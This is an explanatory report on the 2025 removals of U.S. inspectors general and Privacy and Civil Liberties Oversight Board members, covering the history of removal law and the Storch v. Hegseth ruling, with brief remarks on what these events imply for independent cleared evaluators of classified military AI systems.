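# The 2025 removals of inspectors general and privacy board members, and what they mean for cleared evaluators of military AI

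## How Congress built and protected watchdogs over secret programmes, 1978 to 2024

An inspector general audits and investigates a United States federal agency from within and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the privacy board) is a five-seat federal body that reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes. These officials hold security clearances because some of what they examine is classified. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed about 17 inspectors general and three members of the privacy board. Several of them sued, and the main question in their cases was how far Congress can protect such officials from removal by the President.

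The answer also matters for people who test military AI systems, many of which are classified. A cleared AI evaluator is a person or office with the clearances to test such a system independently of those who build or field it. The evaluator would be in roughly the same position as an inspector general or a privacy board member, depending on the executive branch for access and pay while sometimes having to report findings that its officials would rather not hear.

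### Why secret programmes need cleared overseers

Outsiders can scrutinise an ordinary government programme. Reporters can request records, academics can ask for data, and people it has harmed can sue. Classification prevents most of this, because reporters have to wait for leaks, researchers cannot study systems they are not allowed to see, and courts need a plaintiff who knows enough to bring a case. That leaves cleared oversight, which is scrutiny by people who hold clearances but do not run the programme.

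Much of the intelligence that the privacy board can see is "formally or practically unavailable to most of Congress", according to the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), which eleven members filed in support of the removed board members. The brief argues for one side of a lawsuit, but on this point the members are describing their own access.

The usual example is the telephone records programme. After the attacks of September 2001, the government used Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a foreign intelligence provision, to collect the domestic phone records of a large fraction of Americans. Swire (2025) recounts in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* that Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in 2013, the privacy board concluded in January 2014 that it was unlawful, and Congress ended the broad authority in 2015.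 Swire, a law professor who sat on President Obama's review group after the leaks, places this in a longer history that includes the surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. and the Senate's Church Committee, which warned in 1976 of the "tendency of intelligence activities to expand beyond their initial scope". The case supports cleared oversight a little less than he suggests, because the leak came before the board's review. Still, once the board looked, it could both check the classified facts and say publicly what the law allowed, which hardly anyone else could do.

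### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Inspectors general predate the Inspector General Act of 1978, which governs most of them. Congress gave the State Department an "IG and Comptroller" in 1959, and the Kennedy administration set up an inspector general at the Department of Agriculture in 1962. The modern model came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where Congress created an inspector general in 1976 after its investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditors. Congress added another at the new Department of Energy in 1977. The 1978 Act created 12 more, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. By July 2026 there were 70.

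The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets the terms of an inspector general's job. For the large departments and agencies, the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of integrity" and professional ability. Within the agency, only the head or the next officer down has general supervision of the inspector general, and neither may stop an audit or investigation or block a subpoena.

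Inspectors general also report to Congress, which they must keep "fully and currently informed" about problems in their agency's programmes. They write a report every six months, and the agency head must send it to Congress unaltered within 30 days, with any comments. For a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the deadline is seven days. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, a legal analysis for the Congressional Research Service, describes inspectors general as "responsible to different masters" because the President can remove them, the agency head supervises them, and Congress expects to hear from them.

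The reports are worth reading because inspectors general have a statutory right to "timely access to all records" available to their agency, as well as access to its head and staff. They can subpoena outsiders such as contractors, but not federal agencies, so they cannot use a subpoena if their own department refuses to hand over a document. They can recommend changes, but the agency decides whether to make them.

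The rules are weaker where the secrets are military. Congress gave the Defense Department its inspector general in 1982, and the U.S. Code places that official under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary of Defense whenever an inquiry needs information about:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence matters
- other Defense Department units' ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
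- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

In those areas the Secretary may forbid the inspector general to start or finish an audit, see the information, or issue a subpoena, if the Secretary determines that national security requires it. Any test of a fielded military AI system would probably involve at least one of those areas. No court or committee has to approve the decision, but the inspector general has 30 days to send the relevant committees a statement that the Secretary has used the power, and the Secretary then has 30 days to send them the reasons. The director of the CIA has a comparable power over the CIA's inspector general.

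### The removal rule, from 1978 to 2022

The constitutional objection to protecting inspectors general dates back to the drafting of the Act. An early House bill would have required the President to tell both houses of Congress why he had removed an inspector general. In 1977, President Carter's Justice Department called this "an improper restriction on the President's exclusive power to remove" executive officers. As Garvey recounts, the House backed down and substituted an investigation by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The Senate restored the duty to explain, and its version became law.

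Under this compromise, the President could still remove an inspector general for any reason but had to tell Congress why, even if only after the fact. The Senate committee wrote that it expected some justification other than a wish to be rid of an inspector general who was "performing his duties in a way which embarrasses the executive", but it left that expectation out of the bill's text.

Ronald Reagan, the first new President to take office under the Act, ignored the expectation on his inauguration day, January 20, 1981, when he removed all 15 confirmed and acting inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) describes objections from both parties. L. H. Fountain and Frank Horton, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Government Operations Committee, warned that the move could politicise the office. The dispute eased after Reagan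 renominated five of the people he had removed and Congress responded well to his other choices. At a hearing that April, Fountain said his concerns had eased, but he thought the removals had done lasting harm by suggesting that presidents saw inspectors general "in the same light as political appointees", who expect to leave with each administration.

No incoming President repeated the 1981 removals until 2025. For 44 years, inspectors general stayed on through changes of party in the White House. Garvey thinks the duty to notify Congress and the Act's other protections arguably deterred presidents from treating inspectors general as officials who serve at the President's pleasure. That may be right, but for most of that period presidents only had to notify Congress after removing an inspector general, and the memory of 1981 may have deterred them as much as the statute did.

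In 2008 Congress moved the notice earlier, requiring the President to send both houses his reasons at least 30 days before a removal so that members had time to argue with him. The House had voted to go further, with a for-cause protection that would have allowed dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Inspectors general were divided on the idea. One worry, which the Government Accountability Office had recorded in 2006, was that an inspector general who was hard to remove might become isolated from the agency head and the rest of the agency. The Senate committee said that advance notice "does not alter the President's ultimate authorities" over executive branch employees.

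The new rule was first tested within a year, and it gave little protection. In June 2009 President Obama told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the Corporation for National and Community Service, and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period. Legislators asked for specifics; the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020) cites a letter from Senator Joseph Lieberman and colleagues. Walpin sued and lost. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Obama's explanation met the "minimal statutory mandate" and that the Act delayed only the removal, so an inspector general had no right to keep working in the meantime. Walpin had asked for a writ of mandamus, which a court grants only where an official has breached a clear duty, and the judges found no clear duty to explain further.

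President Trump took the same approach in the spring of 2020. He notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence community, and Steve Linick, inspector general at the State Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, he wrote that he "no longer" had "confidence" in each of them. A bipartisan group of senators responded that "an expression of lost confidence, without further explanation, is not sufficient". Over the same weeks he replaced two acting inspectors general, which the Act did not clearly restrict. He replaced Glenn Fine at the Defense Department with the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general. He gave the Transportation Department job to Howard Elliott, who was then running one of that department's own agencies, the Pipeline and Hazardous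 Materials Safety Administration.

The Securing Inspector General Independence Act of December 2022 appears to address the problems these episodes exposed. Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, have described its sponsors as bipartisan. The Act required presidents, who had previously written only a line about confidence, to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", along with details of any inquiry into the inspector general that bore on the removal. It also stopped them from using leave to empty the office during the 30-day waiting period, by barring non-duty status in that time unless the President determined that the person posed a threat in the workplace. At any other time, leave normally required 15 days' notice to Congress. When a post fell vacant, the inspector general's first assistant would take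 over automatically. The President could choose someone else only from the staff of an inspector general's office, and only after another 30-day notice with reasons.

Under the statute in force in January 2025, the President could remove an inspector general on any grounds, but Congress had to receive the detailed, case-specific reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand (the notice-and-reasons rule). This requirement can be missed in the printed Code. Congress amended the old Act four days before re-enacting it as part of Title 5, so the main text still requires only "reasons" and the stronger wording is in the notes underneath. For the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community, who work under separate statutes, the notice goes only to the congressional intelligence committees.

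A president had used the 2022 rule once before Trump returned to office. In March 2024 Joe Biden gave Congress notice that he would remove Martin Dickman, inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. He told Congress more about his reasons than earlier presidents had, including about a misconduct investigation, but Senator Grassley still called the explanation inadequate.

### The privacy board

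The privacy board originated in a 2004 recommendation by the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001. The commission called for a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties as counterterrorism powers grew. Congress created one the same year, but put it in the Executive Office of the President. All five members served "at the pleasure of" the President, as the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2010) explains, and only the chair and vice chair needed Senate approval. The eleven members of Congress argue in their brief that White House influence kept this first board from doing its job.

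In August 2007 Congress rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent agency within the executive branch. The 2025 lawsuit was about whether that change took away the President's power to remove members at will.

The rebuilt board has a full-time chair and four part-time members. No more than three of the five may belong to the same party. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a plain-language summary of the statute, the President appoints all five to renewable six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and the board needs a quorum of three to act. Members and staff hold security clearances.

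The board reviews the executive branch's actions against terrorism and advises agencies on privacy and civil liberties, but it cannot fine anyone, issue regulations or stop a programme. The statute, reproduced in PCLOB's *42 USC 2000ee* (2024), requires it to report at least twice a year to committees of Congress, including both intelligence committees. Its influence comes from reading classified records and publishing what it can. Besides the phone records report, it produced two large studies, in 2014 and 2023, of surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which targets foreigners abroad but also collects their communications with Americans. Members of both houses drew on that work when they amended the law, and Swire lists three federal appeals court decisions that relied on the board's reports.

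### Removal law as it stood in January 2025

The Constitution sets out how the President appoints officers but not how he dismisses them, so the Supreme Court has had to supply the rule. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court read the President's removal power broadly and struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. It reasoned that the President must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and cannot do so through people he is unable to dismiss. The Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It held that Congress could give members of the Federal Trade Commission for-cause protection, because it regarded the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Part of that work was investigating and reporting for Congress, which is close to what the privacy board does. In *Wiener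 v. United States* (1958), the Court went further and protected a member of a war claims commission even though the statute had no removal clause.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) added an exception for some inferior officers, meaning officers supervised by another appointed officer rather than directly by the President. The Court upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor with a narrow brief and no power to make policy. Later rulings began to narrow Congress's power to protect officials from removal. In 2010 the Court refused to let Congress stack one layer of for-cause protection on top of another, and in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) it held that a single director with significant executive power must be removable at will, meaning at any time and for any reason. The majority described the President's removal power as the rule, with two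 narrow exceptions for multimember expert bodies without substantial executive power and for inferior officers with limited duties.

Garvey concluded in 2021 that a for-cause law would probably be constitutional for most inspectors general, who investigate and recommend but make no policy, though he warned of "significant uncertainty" while the case law was still changing. Congress never passed such a law, so the question stayed theoretical. Existing law did require the President to communicate reasons for removing an inspector general, but a footnote in *Seila Law* suggested that this offered little protection. The Court observed that a similar duty in the law on the Comptroller of the Currency did not stop a President from removing the Comptroller for any reason. The privacy board had a more favourable precedent in *Humphrey's Executor* until the Court overruled that case in June 2026,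 as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

### Four ways to disable an overseer

Removal gets most of the attention, and it works partly by influencing the officials who stay. The Supreme Court once observed that an official must "fear and, in the performance of his functions, obey" whoever has the power to dismiss him. An inspector general who sees a colleague dismissed after an awkward report will understand the risk without being told. But a government can also reduce scrutiny without removing its overseers.

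The executive branch can cut off a watchdog's access because it issues the clearances and holds the files. The Secretary of Defense also has a lawful and permanent power to halt an inquiry. Agencies have withheld records even without the use of that power, as inspectors general complained to a House committee in 2014, and Congress strengthened their access rights in 2016. The intelligence community's inspector general now has to certify in each semiannual report whether the office has had "full and direct access to all information" it needs. This requirement will expose a refusal but will not make the agency hand over the records.

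An administration can also weaken an inspector general more slowly, by restricting the office's money. Since 1988 the inspectors general of the large agencies have had their own appropriations accounts, which makes it harder for an agency to spend their budget on something else. Congress also receives their original budget request alongside the President's figure, with a comment if that figure would "substantially inhibit" their work. The 30 inspectors general of smaller bodies, such as boards and government corporations, have no separate account. Even those with a separate account depend on the White House budget office to release the money Congress has appropriated, a step called apportionment.

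The last route, loss of a quorum, works only against a board. When an inspector general leaves, the first assistant steps in and the office keeps working. The privacy board lacks a quorum whenever three of its five seats are empty, whether the President removed the members or never filled the seats. The rebuilt board had no quorum for its first five years. Congress created it in August 2007, but President Obama did not complete his slate of nominees until December 2011, and the Senate confirmed the first four in August 2012, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

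PCLOB lost its quorum again in 2017, when resignations and expired terms left a single part-time member. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the agency had very few formal powers until the President nominated new members. The board later wrote a policy for operating without a quorum, which it calls sub-quorum. Under the 2024 version, staff and any remaining members may continue to brief Congress and finish certain reports, but each report must state that the board has no quorum and be issued in the name of the individual members or the staff.

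## The removals of January 2025

The White House removed the privacy board members and the inspectors general in the first eight days of President Trump's second term. The board members had two days' warning, and the inspectors general had none. Members of both groups later sued, so court files contain their dismissal emails and a fairly detailed account of what happened inside their agencies.

### The privacy board, January 21 to 27

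When Trump took office on January 20, 2025, the board had four members and one empty seat. Three were Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The fourth, Beth Williams, was a Republican who served part-time. Trump had first nominated LeBlanc and Felten, in 2018. LeBlanc's second term ran to January 2028. Felten's term ended on January 29, 2025, but the law let him stay as a holdover until a successor arrived, for up to another year. Franklin was already a holdover and would have had to leave on January 29 anyway.

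According to LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025), the first email arrived at 6:54 p.m. on Tuesday, January 21. It came from Trent Morse, deputy director of the White House personnel office, who asked each of them to resign by close of business on Thursday, January 23. If they did not, he wrote, "your position will be terminated". He gave no reason. Franklin received the same request. LeBlanc and Felten did not resign.

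Accounts differ on when the dismissals happened. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025), an interview with LeBlanc, dates them to January 22, before the deadline had passed. The better source is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Judge Reggie Walton wrote in LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit. By his account, the two men kept working through Monday, January 27, which the government did not dispute. They lost access to their board email that day. Morse later confirmed in a message to their personal addresses that their positions had ended "on Thursday, January 23, 2025, at 17:01".

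The White House carried out the removals on January 27 and backdated them to just after the deadline. The government maintained that the first email had already given notice of the January 23 date. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the President's order, Morse replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action." Felten also asked and got no answer.

Williams's role is less certain. LeBlanc and Felten alleged, based on what board staff had told them, that on January 23 she ordered staff to stay late to process the removals. On January 27, they said, Morse told her to go ahead, and she had staff cut off her colleagues' email and access to the board's offices. The government objected that this was hearsay, but Walton considered the evidence and treated it as undisputed because the government had not otherwise contested it. LeBlanc and Felten also alleged that Williams had encouraged the White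 House to dismiss them, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for a claim a party believes but cannot yet prove. Walton left that allegation out of his statement of the facts.

Williams was now the only member, and the board had lost its quorum. The government argued that it did not need cause to dismiss LeBlanc and Felten, and it never claimed to have dismissed them for cause.

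### The inspectors general, January 24 to 27

On the evening of Friday, January 24, the same White House office began emailing inspectors general. Phyllis Fong, who had held the post at the Agriculture Department since 2002, received her email at 7:37 p.m. from Sergio Gor, the director of presidential personnel. In two sentences, Gor wrote that "due to changing priorities" her position was "terminated, effective immediately", and thanked her for her service. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, which Fong, Storch, Missal and five other removed officials filed on February 12, reproduces the email. Fong's seven co-plaintiffs received essentially the same email from Gor or Morse.

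The usual count of those removed is 17, the figure given in Associated Press' *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* (2025) and Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*. Storch and his fellow plaintiffs, who knew most of the people involved, wrote only of "nearly a score", so the number is best given as "about 17". The total also depends on whether it includes later removals. In early February, Trump dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the U.S. Agency for International Development, in a separate decision.

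The eight plaintiffs came from:

- the Department of Defense (Robert Storch)
- the Department of State (Cardell Richardson)
- the Department of Veterans Affairs (Michael Missal)
- the Department of Health and Human Services (Christi Grimm)
- the Department of Agriculture (Phyllis Fong)
- the Department of Education (Sandra Bruce)
- the Department of Labor (Larry Turner)
- the Small Business Administration (Hannibal "Mike" Ware)

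Trump also removed Mark Greenblatt at Interior and Eric Soskin at Transportation. The only cabinet-level inspectors general who kept their jobs were those at Justice and Homeland Security, according to an NBC News report relayed by Stars and Stripes (2025). The plaintiffs say their eight offices alone oversaw more than $5 trillion in annual spending and about 80 percent of the federal workforce.

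### How the removals took effect

The emails did not comply with the notice-and-reasons rule, which required giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation for each removal. The plaintiffs argued that the emails therefore had no legal effect and that all the inspectors general were still in office. Fong acted on that view and came to work as normal on Monday, January 27. She attended several meetings before Agriculture Department employees cut off her computer access, took her computer and phone, and deactivated her badge. She then collected her belongings and left the building.

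Storch and colleagues describe much the same steps at all eight agencies. The inspectors general lost their email accounts, official files, networks, phones and identity cards, and could no longer enter their offices. The agencies also moved to stop their pay. Trump had not found that any of the plaintiffs posed a threat in the workplace, but the 2022 limits on putting inspectors general on leave did not help them. Those limits cover a notice period, and there was none because the agencies treated the removals as complete.

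A lockout does the most damage to people who work on secret programmes. An auditor of farm subsidies who loses her office can still read public budgets, interview farmers and write from memory, but officials who review classified surveillance must leave their notes, drafts and evidence on government networks. They may not take copies home, and they generally need the government's approval to publish even what they remember. LeBlanc and Felten were working on a new report about Section 702 surveillance when they lost their accounts. They said it would have needed an extensive review for accuracy and classification before release, so they could not have finished it privately.

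A cleared AI evaluator who was removed would probably be worse off than a lawyer who had studied a surveillance programme, because the lawyer would still remember the legal argument. Test results are hard to defend without the system and the records of what it did, and for a classified system both would be on a network the evaluator could no longer enter. The agency could therefore stop the work without refuting the findings or even knowing what they were.

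### The officials who covered defence and intelligence

Robert Storch had the broadest access to military secrets among the plaintiffs. He became inspector general of the Defense Department in December 2022 and led about 1,865 civilian employees, who oversaw a budget of roughly $850 billion and nearly 3 million military and civilian personnel. He also chaired a council of more than 40 inspectors general, auditors and heads of criminal investigation from across the military. Before that he spent four years as inspector general of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Trump had nominated him for that post. There he launched the office's first public website, where it posted its unclassified reports.

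At the Pentagon, Storch investigated the hospitalisations of Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and found that officials had not made legally required notifications on several occasions. A Democratic president had appointed both men.

Cardell Richardson had been at the State Department for eight months, but he had served for more than six years as inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Sandra Bruce, whom Trump removed from the Education Department, had once led inspections at the same agency. Larry Turner, from Labor, had worked in the Defense Department inspector general's office. Few people have experience in defense and intelligence oversight, and the government lost several of them in one evening. The three privacy board members, who had spent years reviewing counterterrorism surveillance, were gone by the following Monday.

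Some critics suspect a narrower motive. The advocacy group American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* notes that Storch's office had opened a review in late 2024 of whether SpaceX was following federal reporting rules meant to protect state secrets. SpaceX belongs to Elon Musk, then a close ally of the President, and Fong's office had earlier investigated another of his companies, Neuralink. This is weak evidence of motive, because Musk's companies deal with many agencies and the White House removed nearly every cabinet-level inspector general, so it was likely to remove some who had looked into his companies. The removals could still have affected those inquiries, whatever the motive.

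### The White House's reasons

The administration gave three somewhat inconsistent explanations for removing the inspectors general. The emails cited only "changing priorities", not performance. On January 25, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that he did not know the people concerned, but that "some people thought that some were unfair, some were not doing their job". He did not name any. A White House statement that month, quoted by Government Executive, called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies".

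The charge of partisanship is hard to apply to the whole group. Trump had appointed Soskin and Ware, and Missal had served throughout Trump's first term. An individual inspector general could still have been biased, but the White House did not present a specific case.

Trump also called the removals "a very standard thing to do" and compared them to replacing U.S. attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district. The only precedent was Reagan's removal of inspectors general in 1981, which Trump had not followed in 2017.

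A more serious defence came from one of the people Trump removed. Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, sided with the administration against his former colleagues. He starts from the reasoning in *Myers* and adds that voters cannot fairly hold a president responsible for the work of officers he cannot dismiss. He thinks this applies especially when a new administration begins. He argues that inspectors general stayed on from one president to the next because of a tradition "founded in presidential respect rather than in law", and says he had warned colleagues that they would endanger this tradition if they seemed to favour one administration's priorities.

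Soskin also argues that answering to the President makes inspectors general stronger inside their agencies. He considers them principal officers, who answer directly to the President rather than to another appointed official. He writes that this standing lets an inspector general say no to a cabinet secretary in person. The plaintiffs had described themselves as employees of the government, and he thought this would make agency heads take their successors less seriously.

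I think this argument has some merit, because an inspector general known to have the President's confidence may well get more cooperation from a reluctant department. But it applies only when the resistance comes from the department. If the President favours the programme under review, an inspector general who serves at his pleasure has no higher official to turn to within the executive branch. The appeal to tradition is also weak. If inspectors general lose the President's respect by taking sides, I would expect him to name those who did, but most of the inspectors general he removed received the same email. The President could also have followed the statute and still chosen his own inspectors general, by writing to Congress and waiting 30 days.

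The case for letting a president choose his own watchdogs is weaker still for the privacy board. It had one vacancy, and Franklin's seat was about to open. With Williams already there, Trump could have gained a Republican majority without removing anyone if the Senate had confirmed two nominees. Instead, he dismissed all the Democrats and left the board unable to act. LeBlanc and Felten alleged that this was the purpose, and the White House gave them no reason for their removal.

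### The first objections, and the administration's reply

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, through which federal inspectors general coordinate their work, made the first formal objection. Its chair was Ware, whom Trump had just removed from the Small Business Administration. Ware replied to the emails with a letter saying that the removals were unlawful and therefore void, because Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a record of the lawsuit, lists the letter among the exhibits the plaintiffs gave the court two days after suing.

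Senators Grassley and Durbin wrote to Trump on January 28 that Congress had not received the notice or the case-specific reasons the law required, and asked him to provide that information immediately. Their letter mattered politically because Grassley was a senior Republican. Several other members of Congress wrote to urge the reinstatement of one or more of the plaintiffs. In February, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the lawsuit.

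Trump had not publicly answered Grassley and Durbin by February 12, when the inspectors general sued. Later that month, the administration's lawyers argued in court that the President could dismiss an inspector general without waiting out the 30-day period, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. Even if correct, that argument did not address the senators' other complaint, that Trump had not given Congress his reasons for the removals. According to the plaintiffs, he still had not done so when they sued.

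## The inspectors general in court, 2025: an unlawful removal without reinstatement

Eight of the inspectors general whom President Trump removed sued him and their agency heads on February 12, 2025, in the federal district court in Washington. Their case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, tested the notice-and-reasons rule, the main protection Congress had given them against removal. On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, found that Trump had broken the rule but refused to reinstate them.

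### The complaint and the emergency motion

Storch and his fellow plaintiffs made two claims under the Inspector General Act, one that the President had not given the required 30 days' notice and one that he had not given the required reasons. They accepted that his reasons did not have to amount to cause, and they asked to keep their posts only until he removed them by the procedure in the Act.

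The inspectors general considered themselves still in office, so they accused the agency heads who had taken away their badges and email of interfering with their duties. They asked the court to declare the removals void, order the agency heads to stop obstructing them, and award back pay. Because the order would be directed at the agency heads, the court would not have to issue one to the President, which judges are very reluctant to do.

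On February 14 the plaintiffs filed an emergency motion for immediate reinstatement, which Reyes heard by video that afternoon. The hearing lasted ten minutes, and she threatened sanctions if the plaintiffs did not withdraw the motion at once, according to a New York Times account relayed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. She gave the government a week to respond to the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, which would have reinstated them while the case continued.

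The timing mattered because the right at stake lasted only 30 days. If Trump had sent Congress proper notice on January 24, he could have removed all eight on February 23. Only an emergency order could have restored any of that month, and the plaintiffs did not ask for one until three weeks of it had passed. Two days were left when the government filed its response on February 21.

### The government's answer

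The Act's wording gives a little support to the government's argument that the President did not have to wait 30 days. It first provides that the President may remove an inspector general and only then requires him to send Congress his reasons, so failing to send them might leave the power to remove intact. But the reasons must reach Congress at least 30 days "before the removal", which makes little sense if the removal can come first. The appeals court in Gerald Walpin's case had also treated the Act as delaying a removal.

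The government's larger argument was that the Act was an "unconstitutional intrusion" on the President's powers, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). If that was right, the missing notice would not matter, because Congress could never have required it. Two supporting briefs explained the reasoning.

The State of Florida (2025) filed one of these briefs with 19 other states. It builds on *Myers* and argues that inspectors general fit neither of the exceptions recognised in *Seila Law*. The states objected that, on the plaintiffs' reading, the President would have to keep an inspector general he did not fully trust for at least 15 days and justify the removal to Congress.

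The states also claimed an interest of their own, saying they had given up power to the federal government on the understanding that voters could hold the people who used it accountable. This argument fits regulators better than inspectors general, who do not regulate anyone. The authorities the brief lists include challenges to the Federal Trade Commission's ban on non-compete agreements and to the National Labor Relations Board, both of which can bind private employers.

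The other brief came from Soskin, the former Transportation Department inspector general, with the help of the conservative legal group America First Legal. He argues that inspectors general are principal officers partly because an agency head can neither remove them nor put them on leave. As an example of their independence, he cites a meeting on the morning of the removals, where many inspectors general, including several of the plaintiffs, discussed Trump's orders on in-person work and diversity programmes. Most planned to carry out the orders independently of their agencies and report directly to the White House.

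Soskin also disputes that inspectors general have narrow duties. They can subpoena private companies, and some of their staff carry guns and make arrests. The inspector general at Health and Human Services made 2,754 referrals to prosecutors in fiscal year 2024. Soskin thinks the plaintiffs could not stress how much they oversaw and also present themselves as minor officials.

That is a fair criticism of their claim to be ordinary employees, but it is less convincing for the Defense Department, where the Secretary can halt inquiries that touch on operational plans or intelligence. Storch therefore looked more like an inferior officer than the other plaintiffs did.

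Even if Soskin is right that inspectors general are principal officers, their rank alone does not prove his argument. The removal precedents he relies on mostly concern laws that restricted a president's grounds for dismissal or, in *Myers*, required the Senate's consent. The notice-and-reasons rule does neither. Soskin answers that principal officers must be removable "immediately, for any reason or no reason at all", so the dispute is mainly over whether the president must be able to remove them without delay.

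Having to write to Congress and wait 30 days seems a small burden on a president who can still dismiss any inspector general. A defender of the administration could reply that an unwanted official with subpoena power can do a lot in a month, and that if Congress can require 30 days' notice, it might later require 300. Reyes decided the case without settling this question.

### The hearing and the six-month wait

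Reyes's questions on March 6 showed her doubts. She asked the plaintiffs to explain their irreparable harm, meaning injury that money or a later judgment cannot repair, which a plaintiff normally has to show to get an injunction. She also asked why reinstatement would serve the public interest if the plaintiffs might serve only 30 days, all on administrative leave. The two sides then agreed to argue the preliminary and permanent injunctions together.

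At the hearing on March 27, the judge questioned whether reinstatement made practical sense but seemed open to the argument that the President had to follow the statute, Law360 reported. She worried that returning the plaintiffs for a few weeks would be disruptive. But she was uncomfortable with letting Trump break the law without consequence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

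The plaintiffs then waited six months for a decision. Between March and May, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight posts. The plaintiffs sent the court three notices of recent developments and asked it to rule quickly. By the week of the decision, the Senate had confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general at Veterans Affairs, Government Executive reported, although Michael Missal maintained that he still held that office. The ruling came 224 days after the complaint, more than seven times the notice period.

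### The ruling of September 24

Reyes needed little analysis to find a violation, because Congress had received neither advance notice nor reasons. She wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). The plaintiffs had pointed out that nobody in the administration claimed to have complied.

Reyes found that Trump had violated the text of the Act but did not decide whether the Act was constitutional, so her finding was narrower than some headlines suggested. If a higher court held that Congress could not impose the rule, the violation would have no legal consequences. She took that possibility seriously, describing the precedents that limit removal as on thin and "rapidly melting" ice.

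She said the plaintiffs had "compelling arguments" for reinstatement, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but that precedent required them to show irreparable harm. She assumed for this purpose that the Act was valid and asked how its breach had harmed them. They had lost at most 30 days of service, and she held that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

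Both sides accepted that the President could remove an inspector general. Reyes therefore called the missing notice a "statutory violation, not a structural breach" and did not consider it serious enough to justify an injunction.

The plaintiffs' financial losses would not have helped their case for reinstatement much, because a court can award lost salary later. According to their complaint, seven of the eight also had a statutory right to return to the senior career service.

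Reyes added that reinstatement would not last, because Trump could send Congress a proper notice with reasons and lawfully remove the plaintiffs again 30 days later.

In March Reyes had also raised the possibility that the president could put the plaintiffs on leave during the notice period, but the 2022 limits on leave would have made this harder. He might have declared them a threat in the workplace after losing in court, but Reyes did not need to assume this, because a new notice would have been enough to remove them.

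Because the parties had combined the two stages, Reyes treated the motion as a request for a permanent injunction and denied it. The plaintiffs therefore lost their bid for a reinstatement order altogether, not only while the case continued.

Reyes left back pay undecided because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case over Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. Two days before her ruling, the Supreme Court had suspended a lower court order letting Slaughter keep working. Reyes thought the decision in that case might also affect the inspectors general. They would have no claim to pay for a breach of the notice rule if Congress could not impose it. Otherwise, they might be owed a month's salary, or much more if the court accepted that their removals had never taken effect.

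Reyes stayed the case and told the parties to report back within 14 days of the Supreme Court's decision, which came in June 2026. She wrote that the plaintiffs "deserved better from their government".

### Whether a 30-day rule can have a remedy

Reyes applied the law on injunctions fairly conventionally, but her reasoning leaves the notice-and-reasons rule almost unenforceable. An inspector general removed without notice has lost at most 30 days in office, so a court following her would refuse reinstatement every time. When Congress writes a weaker protection, a president who ignores it causes a smaller injury, which makes it harder for a judge to intervene.

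The plaintiffs had also invoked mandamus, the remedy that Walpin was refused in 2011. Trump, unlike Obama, had given Congress no explanation, so the breach was clearer. But the federal mandamus statute covers duties owed to the plaintiff, and the Act tells the President to write to Congress. A removed inspector general would have to persuade a court that the President owed them this duty too.

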